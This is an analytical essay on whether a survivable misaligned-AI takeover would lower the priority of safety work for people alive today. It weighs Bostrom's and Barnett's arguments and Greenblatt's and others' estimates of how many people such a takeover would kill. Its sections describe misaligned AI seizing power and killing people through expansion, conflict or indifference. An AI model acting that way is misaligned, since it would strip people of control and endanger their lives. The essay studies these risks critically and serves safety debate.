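# Does a survivable AI takeover make AI safety a low priority for people alive today? The argument and the replies

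## The argument from a survivable takeover to faster AI development

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence seizes effectively all power from humans. The AI in such scenarios is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. It is also misaligned, meaning that its aims go seriously against what its developers intended. An aligned AI reliably acts in the interests of the people it is meant to serve. Those people could be a single company or government, so an aligned AI could still be bad for everyone else.

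An AI could take all the power and still leave most people now alive living, which would make the takeover survivable in a limited sense. Many warnings about AI instead treat takeover and human extinction as a single event, as in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. The possibility of a survivable takeover is the basis for an argument that people alive today have little to fear from misaligned AI and much to gain from advanced AI, and so have good reason to want it soon.

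The argument is based only on the interests of people who exist today ("the living"). It assumes a person-affecting moral view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, a death is bad because somebody loses a life, but a possible person who never comes into existence loses nothing. The rival, impersonal view gives weight to everyone who might ever live, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case of this kind in a 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste". He argued that a civilisation that spread through space could hold more than 10^23 human lives, so even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction would outweigh saving billions of people sooner.

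Matthew Barnett, an advocate of faster AI development, rejects that reasoning in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He argues that an asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably go on to build its own civilisation. Humanity's destruction would still be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he would weigh that harm to them against what AI could do for them. He adds that nobody can forecast a policy's effects over billions of years, and that nobody tries to do so in debates about housing or war.

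### The argument in premises

1. Without radical medical progress, everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades.
2. Advanced AI could bring that progress in time for many of them.
3. A misaligned AI that took over would probably not kill most people.
4. So the living would lose little from a takeover, and they lose much from delay.
5. So AI safety is a low priority for the living, and speed is a high one.

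The mortality premise needs little defence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

Barnett defends the medical premise with an argument from symmetry. Nearly every story about AI killing everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI, such as one that could master molecular nanotechnology. An AI that powerful could also cure ageing, so anyone who fears the power has to grant the possible benefit. A reader of Barnett's essay objected that curing ageing is harder because it is a narrow target, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. The objection is fair, but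 it doesn't refute the premise, which is only that AI *could* bring the cures. It does raise doubts about whether a misaligned AI would use its abilities that way.

Barnett doubts that people alive today could get the medical benefits of AI without the danger by building only narrow scientific tools. He observes that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines, because they needed whole industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. By the same reasoning, he expects that a better medical AI would not reverse ageing on its own. He thinks that would take general agents able to do most kinds of work, which are the systems that worry people.

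The survival premise rests on how few resources an AI would need to spare people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the available resources. Even a weak motive to spare people might therefore be enough, though perhaps not if the AI were in a great hurry.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that most people would survive a takeover to the claim that the survivors would lose little. People can survive a conquest and lose nearly everything that made the future worth wanting. The step works only if life under the AI that took over would be nearly as good as life under an aligned one, a premise the short form of the argument leaves out. The amount of resources needed to preserve the Earth has no bearing on whether that premise is true.

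The conclusion also has two parts, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is to care less about safety work, meaning research and precautions that lower the chance or the harm of a takeover, and the second is to develop AI faster. Much safety work doesn't slow development. For example, a government can pay for more people to test AI systems while companies keep building them. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible may therefore still want that work badly. Someone who isn't worried about a takeover, meanwhile, has no reason to hurry if they also doubt that AI will do much for medicine. The case for caring less about safety requires that a takeover would do little harm to people alive today, while the case for going faster requires that delay would harm them more than the added safety would help them.

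### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom gives the clearest arithmetic for faster development. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of their disease. His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it, and considers only how many more years people alive today can expect to live.

He estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. This is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person of about 20 in a rich country. Roughly 0.07% of such people die each year, and at a constant rate the average life would last 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. He considers this conservative because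 superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infections and suicides.

Now let launching carry a probability x that everyone dies at once. Launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching wins if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So a 97% chance of universal death is the break-even point. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good per year, the break-even point would be 98.6%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

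Nearly all of this depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even in the same tables would be 33.3%. Delays in new treatments matter much less. One of Barnett's readers argued that a new drug takes at least seven years or so to win approval, however fast an AI invents it. If Bostrom's model includes a ten-year lag, with people dying at today's rate in the meantime, a successful launch is still worth about 1,100 years and the break-even is still about 96%.

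The break-even in the go/no-go choice depends heavily on how much people discount future years. The 97% figure assumes that people value their nine-hundredth year as much as their next one. In a later model, Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year. At that rate, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth only about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year expectancy about 18, so the break-even falls to roughly 44%. Bostrom also remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

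In his conclusions, Bostrom extends the model to takeovers that people survive. He says the 97% is a tolerable probability of *extinction*, and that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100% with the given assumptions", because it is far from certain that everyone would die. In footnote 21 he generalises the risk figure, which could be taken as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch, whereas in the simple model either everyone dies or no one does. In footnote 22 he cites the researchers Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt to support the claim about survival, the last for notes on fatalities published by Redwood Research.

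If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, the expected fraction dead would be 50% even if takeover were certain. That is well under 97%, so launching would still beat never launching. But counting only the dead in the risk figure, as the footnote does, means that everyone else receives the full 1,400 years, including people who would depend on the AI that had just killed half of humanity to save them from old age. This assumes that survivors would do about as well as under aligned AI, a premise missing from the short form of the argument. Bostrom does not defend the premise but covers it with the phrase "the given assumptions", which is reasonable for a passing remark but would not be for the main support of a policy.

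In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the person-affecting view and what he calls mundane considerations, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his models of when to launch, the best choice is often to pause for safety shortly before deployment. In a note at the top of the LessWrong copy, he warns that deciding which timeline is best all things considered would require taking other important factors into account.

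Readers on LessWrong still criticized the person-affecting view. One objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that living people want more than life-years, including happiness for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the view is correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view and is worth working out on its own. He also noted that people love their parents as well as their children, which favors faster development.

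The point about what living people want is the more troublesome of the two because it applies even within the person-affecting view. If a living woman wants humanity to go on after her, extinction frustrates her desire. That would count as a loss on a person-affecting view that includes desires as well as years of life. It is hard to say how much weight this loss would add, but it can only make Bostrom's 97% look too permissive.

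### Barnett's case for acceleration

Bostrom describes a trade-off, while Barnett argues for faster AI development. He thinks it is justified largely by the quicker medical advances, greater prosperity and wider range of products it would bring to the billions of people now alive. He counts delay among policies that "impose massive, concrete harms on people alive today" rather than treating it as a neutral default. He denies that someone who dies because a cure was delayed has merely missed out on a benefit.

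He does allow for trades. Delaying AI by one year to cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points would seem to him clearly worthwhile. Delaying it by a decade to cut the probability by one point would not, since nearly a billion people would die in the meantime whom AI might have saved. (Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 620 million in ten years, so "nearly a billion" is on the high side, though the comparison survives the correction.)

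Barnett has also given rough thresholds for whether a person alive today should prefer to delay or accelerate AI. If they think extinction is very likely, above 50% for example, he agrees that delay is rational, because the danger of dying outweighs a small chance of a far better life. If they put the risk below about 15%, he considers acceleration the more pragmatic choice. Elsewhere he gives a single threshold of about one in three, drawing on work by the economist Chad Jones. In Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, the tolerable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and is much higher if AI also lowers death rates.

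These thresholds are far more cautious than 97%, but they apply to extinction, not takeover. Suppose someone who believes people could survive a takeover thinks one is 40% likely and expects only one takeover in four to kill everyone. Their probability of extinction is 10%, which is below Barnett's lower threshold, so they can support faster AI development despite the 40% chance of takeover. This reasoning is valid only if the takeovers that people survive do negligible harm to people alive today.

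Barnett instead bases his case on two empirical beliefs, that the probability of AI directly causing extinction is very low and that delay would do little to lower it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. The analogy is weakest for takeover, because people who had lost all power to one AI could not release a corrected version.

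Barnett doubts that a takeover will happen. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett 2020), he thought it more likely that no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with aims of their own to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, quite possibly to everyone's benefit. This is a prediction about misaligned AI without a takeover, so it offers no reassurance about what would follow one. In the same post he wrote that he probably would not cure ageing if doing so raised extinction risk by 40 percentage points. Under Bostrom's go/no-go model, that trade would easily be worthwhile. One reason for Barnett's refusal may be his partial sympathy for future generations, which he also mentions there.

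Neither Bostrom nor Barnett makes the whole argument. Both accept that people alive today face death without medical progress and that AI could supply that progress. On survival, Bostrom says only that universal death is far from certain, which is weaker than saying that most people would probably live. He does not conclude that AI development should be faster or that safety is a low priority. Barnett accepts the conclusion about speed but rejects the one about safety. He has written that work on aligning AI is clearly valuable for people now alive, and that he generally supports it while opposing a pause. The full argument combines Bostrom's remark about survival with Barnett's case for speed and leaves out Barnett's support for alignment work.

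### The loss fraction

To test the full argument, one needs a measure of how much a takeover would cost the living, with death as only part of the bill. Neither Bostrom nor Barnett supplies one, but a small extension of the go/no-go model does. Define the loss fraction, L, as

L = 1 − (average value of a takeover to the living ÷ value of aligned AI to the living).

If a takeover left the living as well off as aligned AI would, L would be 0. If it killed everyone at once, L would be 1. If it left them, on average, worse off than dead, L would be above 1. L depends on both how many people die and how well the survivors live. If half of humanity died and the rest had lives half as good as under aligned AI, the average value would be a quarter of what aligned AI offers, and L would be 0.75.

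Let p be the probability that launching leads to a takeover, and suppose that otherwise it leads to aligned AI. Aligned AI is worth 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, so a takeover is worth (1 − L) × 1,400 on average. Launching is then worth

(1 − p) × 1,400 + p × (1 − L) × 1,400 = 1,400 × (1 − pL).

Never launching is worth 40, as before. Launching therefore wins when 1,400 × (1 − pL) exceeds 40, which happens when

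p × L < 0.97.

When L = 1, this is Bostrom's original result. For any L below 0.97, the condition holds even at p = 1, so in this model building superintelligence would be better for people alive today than never building it, even if a takeover were certain. The table shows some cases, using a threshold of 1 − 40/1,400.

| What a takeover does to the living | Average value, in years of good life | L | Highest p at which launching still beats never launching |
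|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone at once | 0 | 1 | 97.1% |
| Kills half; the rest live out ordinary lives | 20 | 0.986 | 98.6% |
| Kills nobody; everyone lives out an ordinary life | 40 | 0.971 | 100% (break-even) |
| Kills half; the rest get 1,400 years | 700 | 0.5 | 100%, with room to spare |
| Leaves people, on average, as far below death as aligned AI would lift them above it | −1,400 | 2 | 48.6% |

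A takeover that spares everyone, and lets them live and die as they would have done without AI, has an L of about 0.97. People alive today lose nothing compared with never launching, but they lose 97% of what they could have had with aligned AI. Changing Bostrom's figures does not remove this gap. With the 3% discount rate, the condition becomes p × L < 0.44 and the same takeover has an L of 0.44, so if it is certain to happen, it is again exactly at break-even. However one values the years, a takeover that is certain to happen is tolerable in this model if it leaves people, on average, no worse off than they would have been without superintelligence.

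That condition is easy to meet, and meeting it does not show that people alive today would lose little. Suppose two people both expect a survivable takeover, but one puts L at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Both will find that launching is better than never launching, whatever the value of p. But the first thinks the average living person would lose 140 years of good life in a takeover, while the second thinks the loss would be 1,260 years.

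## How many people a takeover is expected to kill

Even if the survivors of a takeover lost nothing, the deaths would put a lower limit on the loss fraction, L. Anyone who thinks people alive today would lose little from a takeover must therefore think it would kill few of them.

No AI has ever taken over, so every estimate below of how many people a takeover would kill is a judgment. Ryan Greenblatt, who gives the most detailed estimate, describes it as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of probabilities of AI doom as "gut feeling". The estimates are useful mainly for the reasoning behind them.

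### What it would cost an AI to spare people

The one-billionth figure behind the survival premise comes from Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research. Overall, he guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. His definition of death includes altering people without their consent so drastically that they become someone else, and copying their minds into computers if they would object on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes everyone to die, in this broad sense, within 300 years.

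He thinks that, by default, an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. It might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. People would survive only if the AI had some motive to spare them, so their chances depend largely on how strong that motive has to be.

Greenblatt thinks an AI's motive for sparing people could be extremely weak and still be enough, because sparing them would mainly mean a short delay. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as many as possible loses a few whenever it waits. He expects that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would lose it well under a billionth of everything it could eventually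 use. The AI wouldn't have to preserve the Earth, since it could put people in shelters while it wrecked the planet. Keeping them only as digital minds might use a trillionth of its resources.

The motive to keep people alive could come from the AI's own preferences, if training left it caring slightly about them. It could also come from trade, if the AI expects to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. The AI might also engage in "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each expects the other to reason the same way. Greenblatt does not defend these ideas in detail, but he puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%.

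He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would still not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would outweigh the motive. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never act on the motive, as human organisations rarely do a good job on small, easy priorities unrelated to their main work. Multiplying the 85% chance that a small motive exists by the 80% chance that it is enough gives 68%, or roughly 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, but this raises the total only slightly.

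The calculation depends on what "caring slightly" means. Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that would give up a fixed tiny share of its resources, however rich it became. But a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, and an AI could mildly prefer that people live yet prefer even more to keep the galaxy.

### Three routes to mass death

Industrial expansion is the largest source of deaths in Greenblatt's estimate. He gives it about a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. He expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction adds 15 percentage points to that average, disasters that kill a high fraction of people but not everyone add about 7, and smaller disasters add about 7.

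The takeover itself could also kill people. Killing most people might make it easier for an AI to win or to keep power afterwards. Failed attempts by other AIs could kill many people too. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is relatively weak, because it would then be harder for it to be sure of winning without killing people. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies while it still needed them. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average and everyone in 5% of cases.

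Finally, an AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could develop strange preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably drop such a specific preference.

| Route | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
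| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or slightly less allowing for overlap, and Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

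He does not show how he got the 35%, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. In those figures, excluding extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people and the takeover about 21%. If the two are independent, together they kill 34%, and active motives add a little more. The estimate is therefore consistent with his inputs, but that isn't evidence that the inputs are right.

Greenblatt's estimates have fallen considerably. In an earlier online discussion, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. After thinking about it a bit more, he lowered this to about a third. He later lowered it again to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity.

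### Whether an AI would care even slightly

One of Greenblatt's readers accepted the outline of his argument but could not put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans above 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, another 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

If the chance of a small motive is 12.5% instead of 85%, the chance that one exists and suffices falls from about 70% to 10%. With nothing else changed, the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people rises from about 25% to about 90%. Most of the difference between "about half" and "nearly everyone" therefore comes from a single input, and nobody has observed a superintelligence from which to estimate it.

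The reader's best argument is that a takeover would itself be evidence that the AI doesn't care about people in a way that lasts once it is superintelligent. Creating an AI with such lasting care would take a great deal of successful alignment work, and if that much had succeeded, there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good reason to lower the 85%, but it doesn't settle by how much, because an AI could be misaligned enough to seize power and still have some mild regard for people.

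The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued for that possibility in 2023, in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, and complained that the post explained poorly why the figure was closer to 50% than to 1%. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He suspected that most minds have messy preferences, with room for some small concern about the civilisation that built them. He could see putting the chance of such concern as low as 50%, but not 10%.

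Christiano worried most about war between AIs. Moving a few days faster would gain very little for AIs as a whole, but it could decide which of them gets most of the resources, so an AI at war might wreck the human habitat to save those days. He also thought weak AIs might kill many people while taking over, and that some AIs might want the Earth for a giant data centre or dislike humans. He considered all of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources out of complete indifference.

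Soares argued in his post that a completely indifferent AI would use up the biosphere and the sun for energy, and that it would also have a reason to remove people before they built a rival superintelligence. The second reason is weak if the AI is very powerful. As another commenter pointed out, such an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

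In his replies to Christiano, Soares was less absolute than the title of his later book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he did not count as sparing anyone.

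Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight preference for people, much as humans who love nature might still remove child-killing mosquitoes from it. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first. If it gave a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction, or it might decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as examples, not predictions. They expect that the AI wouldn't care about people in the first place, and that caring in the right way is a "narrow target" that rushed developers would miss.

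These examples give more reason to doubt that life after a takeover would be good than to doubt that people would survive it. In another of their cases, an AI governs people by the values of the 2020s forever, which would mean keeping them alive. The dispute is also partly about words. Greenblatt already counts drastic editing as death, so he and Soares could expect much the same events and still disagree about whether to say that the AI had spared anyone.

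An AI could also spare people without caring about them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and robbing them. If people can flee, robbing them without restraint lowers the AI's future income. If they can't, it takes some of what they make but leaves them the rest. People can even make robbery unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on. These incentives exist only if people make something the AI wants, which may be true for a while after a takeover. Once the AI can make everything better itself, threatening to produce less no longer protects them.

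### Estimates from 2026

John-Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* with a much higher estimate, that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. Levin expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, and compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority fall in between. Levin also argues that people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and that either they would win or the AI would exterminate them.

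That is plausible for an AI with only a narrow advantage, but less so for the overwhelmingly powerful AI in Greenblatt's industrial route, which could ignore resistance or contain it with little effort. Levin also makes a point that is harder for Greenblatt to answer, which is that when today's AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona. An AI like that might never work out how little effort it would take to spare people.

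Levin doesn't explain how the 89% was derived from the forecast for all futures, with or without a takeover. That forecast gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% can be reproduced by assuming that takeovers make up exactly the 37% of futures in which AI kills more than 1% of people, and that the 8% group loses half its people on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. If that is the method, it gives no weight to takeovers that kill almost nobody, and much of the dispute is about whether such takeovers would happen.

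The philosopher William MacAskill is far more hopeful. In May 2026, in the discussion under Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he gave the human species a more than 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, of surviving past 2100 after losing power to AI. Much like Greenblatt, he argues that current civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough for a few AIs to care a little about human survival.

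But the species could survive even if nearly everyone alive today died. A few thousand people could carry it on, and MacAskill himself writes of keeping "some humans around". Greenblatt gives the species about a 75% chance of surviving, close to MacAskill's figure, and still expects half of living people to die. MacAskill is also considering a broader set of events than takeover, since he thinks that in most cases where humans lose power, they would feel fairly comfortable about it.

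A commenter called Linch agreed with Levin about the pattern, finding death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than 35%. This would matter a great deal to someone mainly concerned about extinction, but it matters less to people alive today, because a takeover equally likely to kill nobody or everybody gives each of them the same 50% chance of death as one certain to kill half.

### Takeover deaths and ordinary deaths

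Greenblatt writes that, on typical worldviews, it should probably make little difference to what people do whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%. His reason is that even without extinction, humanity would lose its power and the long-run future would probably be much worse. Levin agrees that the number would not change most people's priorities. Christiano also points to the future of civilisation, and adds that a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

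If we count only people alive today, Christiano's second reason still applies, but Greenblatt's mostly does not, because it depends on the long-run future. The death rate in a takeover then determines how many ordinary deaths would be as bad as a given risk of takeover.

About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, each percentage point of takeover risk means 0.01 × 0.5 × 8.2 billion, or 41 million expected deaths. The table gives the same calculation for other death rates.

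| Average share of people a takeover kills | Expected deaths per percentage point of takeover risk | Time for ordinary deaths to reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 million | 24 days |
| 25% | 20.5 million | 4 months |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 41 million | 8 months |
| 89% (Levin) | 73 million | 14 months |

Comparing the number of deaths treats all deaths alike. Ordinary deaths are mostly of old people, while a takeover would kill people of every age. If aligned AI would have given everyone centuries more, this difference hardly matters, since an eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old would lose about the same amount of life. If it would have added only a few years, the average person killed in a takeover would lose much more life than the average person who dies an ordinary death.

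Because a takeover might leave many people alive, Bostrom was right that his go/no-go model can tolerate a higher probability of takeover than of extinction. Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures only weakly support the further claim that most people would probably live, and Levin's contradicts it. The possibility of survival also doesn't show that safety is a low priority. At Greenblatt's death rate, safety work that lowered the risk of takeover by one percentage point without slowing development would prevent 41 million expected deaths, and even at a 5% death rate it would prevent 4.1 million. The expected deaths from one percentage point of risk would be as low as the number of people who die on an ordinary day only if a takeover killed about 0.2% of humanity or less.

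## Life under aligned AI compared with life under a misaligned AI that spares people

Deaths set a minimum for the loss fraction, L. How far L rises above that minimum depends on how good life would be in custody, where a misaligned AI holds all the power but keeps people alive. L stays close to the minimum if custody would be nearly as good as life under aligned AI, but it could be high even when nobody dies if custody would be much worse.

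One reply to the case for caring less about safety is that an aligned AI could give people anything a misaligned AI would give those it spared. If so, people alive today always gain when a takeover becomes less likely and aligned AI becomes more likely by the same amount.

### The dominance reply

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The reply applies this idea to aligned and misaligned AI. Suppose a misaligned AI would house everyone in a pleasant reserve with excellent medicine. An aligned AI could build the same reserve if people wanted it, or something else if they preferred that. So the living cannot do worse on average under the aligned AI, and L cannot be below 0.

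This argument works only if the aligned AI is about as capable as the misaligned one and serves living people in general. It also has to do more than obey, because people might ask an obedient superintelligence for things that hurt them. A misaligned AI with sound ideas about human welfare might then treat them better than they would treat themselves.

In the extended version of Bostrom's model, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to aligned AI gives the average living person 0.01 × L × 1,400 more years of good life. That is almost 14 years if L is 0.97 and about 17 months if L is 0.1.

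But knowing that one outcome dominates another isn't enough to choose a policy. Never building superintelligence would remove the risk of takeover, but it would lead to a future in which the average person has 40 years left. If custody would be worth 700 years, people alive today would do better under a guaranteed takeover than under that policy, even though aligned AI would be better than either.

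A policy that makes alignment more likely may also delay AI, and people will die while they wait for it. The ranking of outcomes alone doesn't show whether the delay is worthwhile. It is enough only for judging a policy that raises the chance of alignment and changes nothing else, such as extra testing that doesn't delay any release.

### What custody might amount to

The case for survival relies on very weak motives, and an AI with such motives might satisfy them in whatever way uses the fewest resources. According to Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, would use the least, shelters would use more, and preserving the Earth would use the most.

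In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates one part of what the most resource-intensive arrangement would require. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light. To let sunlight still reach the Earth, the AI would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, or a little under half a billionth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion fortune, and says Arnault would refuse.

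The comparison shows that even a gift the giver would barely miss requires some motive to give it. It doesn't show that the AI would lack such a motive, and rich people do give money to causes they care about only slightly. But it is a useful warning about what people might lose under an AI's control. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could house them in a shelter lit by lamps, and would have no further reason to leave them the Sun.

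Uploading people would take the fewest resources of any arrangement, but its value is the hardest to judge. A mind running on a computer does not age, and Bostrom notes that uploading with regular backups could give people vastly longer lives than the 1,400 years in his model. But if an AI uploaded everyone and 40% of people would object on reflection, L would be at least 0.4 under Greenblatt's definition of death, even if the uploads lived well.

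People spared by a misaligned AI could have worse medicine, fewer resources and less say over their own affairs than people living under aligned AI. Medicine matters most in Bostrom's model because nearly all of the 1,400 years come from it. Greenblatt does not consider deaths from old age, so someone counted as a survivor in his estimate might still die at eighty of something the AI could have cured.

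Whether the AI would provide the cure for ageing depends on its goal. If the goal is for the people now alive to go on living, the AI has to stop them ageing, or they will die within decades. If the goal is only for humans to exist, it can let everyone now alive grow old and die, as long as they have children. People now alive might live 1,400 more years under the first AI, compared with about 40 under the second.

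Control over one's own affairs is harder to measure in years. One of Bostrom's readers objected that people want, among other things, to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help by explaining the world better and perhaps by improving people's minds, and that most people already use technology they don't understand. His answer is fair for aligned AI, but if a misaligned AI took all the power and spared people, the explanations would come from that AI, and people would have no independent way to check them. They also couldn't change an arrangement they disliked, such as a limit on where they could live or whether they could have children.

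### The loss fraction under different kinds of custody

Let d be the share of people a takeover kills, and let s be the value of the average survivor's life as a share of its value under aligned AI. Then

L = 1 − (1 − d) × s.

Both the length and the quality of life affect s. A survivor who lives 1,400 years, each half as good as a year under aligned AI, has an s of 0.5. A survivor who gets no new medicine and lives another 40 years has an s of 40/1,400, or about 0.03, even if those years are as good as any under aligned AI.

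The table gives L for several combinations. The last two death rates are close to Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates.

| Share of people killed | L if survivors get no new medicine (40 years) | L if they get half the value of life under aligned AI | L if they get 90% of it | L if they get all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.973 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.986 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
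| 89% | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

If survivors get no new medicine, L is almost the same whether the takeover kills nobody or nearly everybody, because everything is measured against the 1,400 years of life that aligned AI could give the average person. That person can expect 20 more years of life if the takeover kills nobody than if it kills half of humanity. Those 20 years are half of what they could expect without superintelligence, but only 1.4% of what aligned AI could give them.

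Deaths matter more when custody is better, because the people who die lose more. If survivors would get 90% of the value of life under aligned AI, cutting the death rate from 50% to zero is worth 630 years to the average person. A low death rate therefore does little to reduce L unless custody is also generous.

This is a serious problem for the argument that the living would lose little because few of them would die. Suppose "little" means a tenth of the value of aligned AI. If the takeover kills more than 10% of people, the loss is greater than that even if the survivors do as well as they would have under aligned AI. If it kills 5%, the survivors must get about 95% of what aligned AI would have given them. If it kills nobody, everyone must still get 90%, which at equal quality of life means 1,260 years each, so the AI would have to cure ageing as well as leave people alone.

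How much an AI gives up to keep people in its custody has little to do with how good that custody is for them. Suppose one AI preserves the Earth but develops no medicine for people, while another wrecks the Earth, moves everyone into shelters and cures ageing there. If life in the shelters is half as good per year as life under aligned AI, L is 0.97 for the first AI and 0.5 for the second. Yet by Greenblatt's ordering, an AI gives up more to preserve the Earth than to run shelters, and a superintelligence would presumably give up very little to make medicine for eight billion people. So knowing that an AI has a weak motive to spare people tells us little about L unless we also know what that motive is for.

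Someone unsure what custody would be like can average over the possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that Greenblatt's 30% chance that the AI has a large motive to keep people alive is also the chance that custody is worth 90% of life under aligned AI, and that survivors otherwise get 40 more years and no new medicine. Then s averages 0.29, and L is 0.71 if the takeover kills nobody and about 0.86 if it kills half of humanity. These values of L could be too high, since an AI with a large motive would probably also kill fewer people. But an AI could want people alive without wanting them to flourish, in which case the values could be too low.

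### A generous AI might give people nearly everything they can use

The best objection to the reply is that aligned AI would be better, but not much better. If a billionth of the reachable universe is a galaxy of 100 billion stars, an AI that gave people that much would give each person now alive about 12 stars. All of humanity today uses only a tiny fraction of one star's energy. An aligned AI might let people have the rest of the universe as well, but it is hard to see what most of them would do with it.

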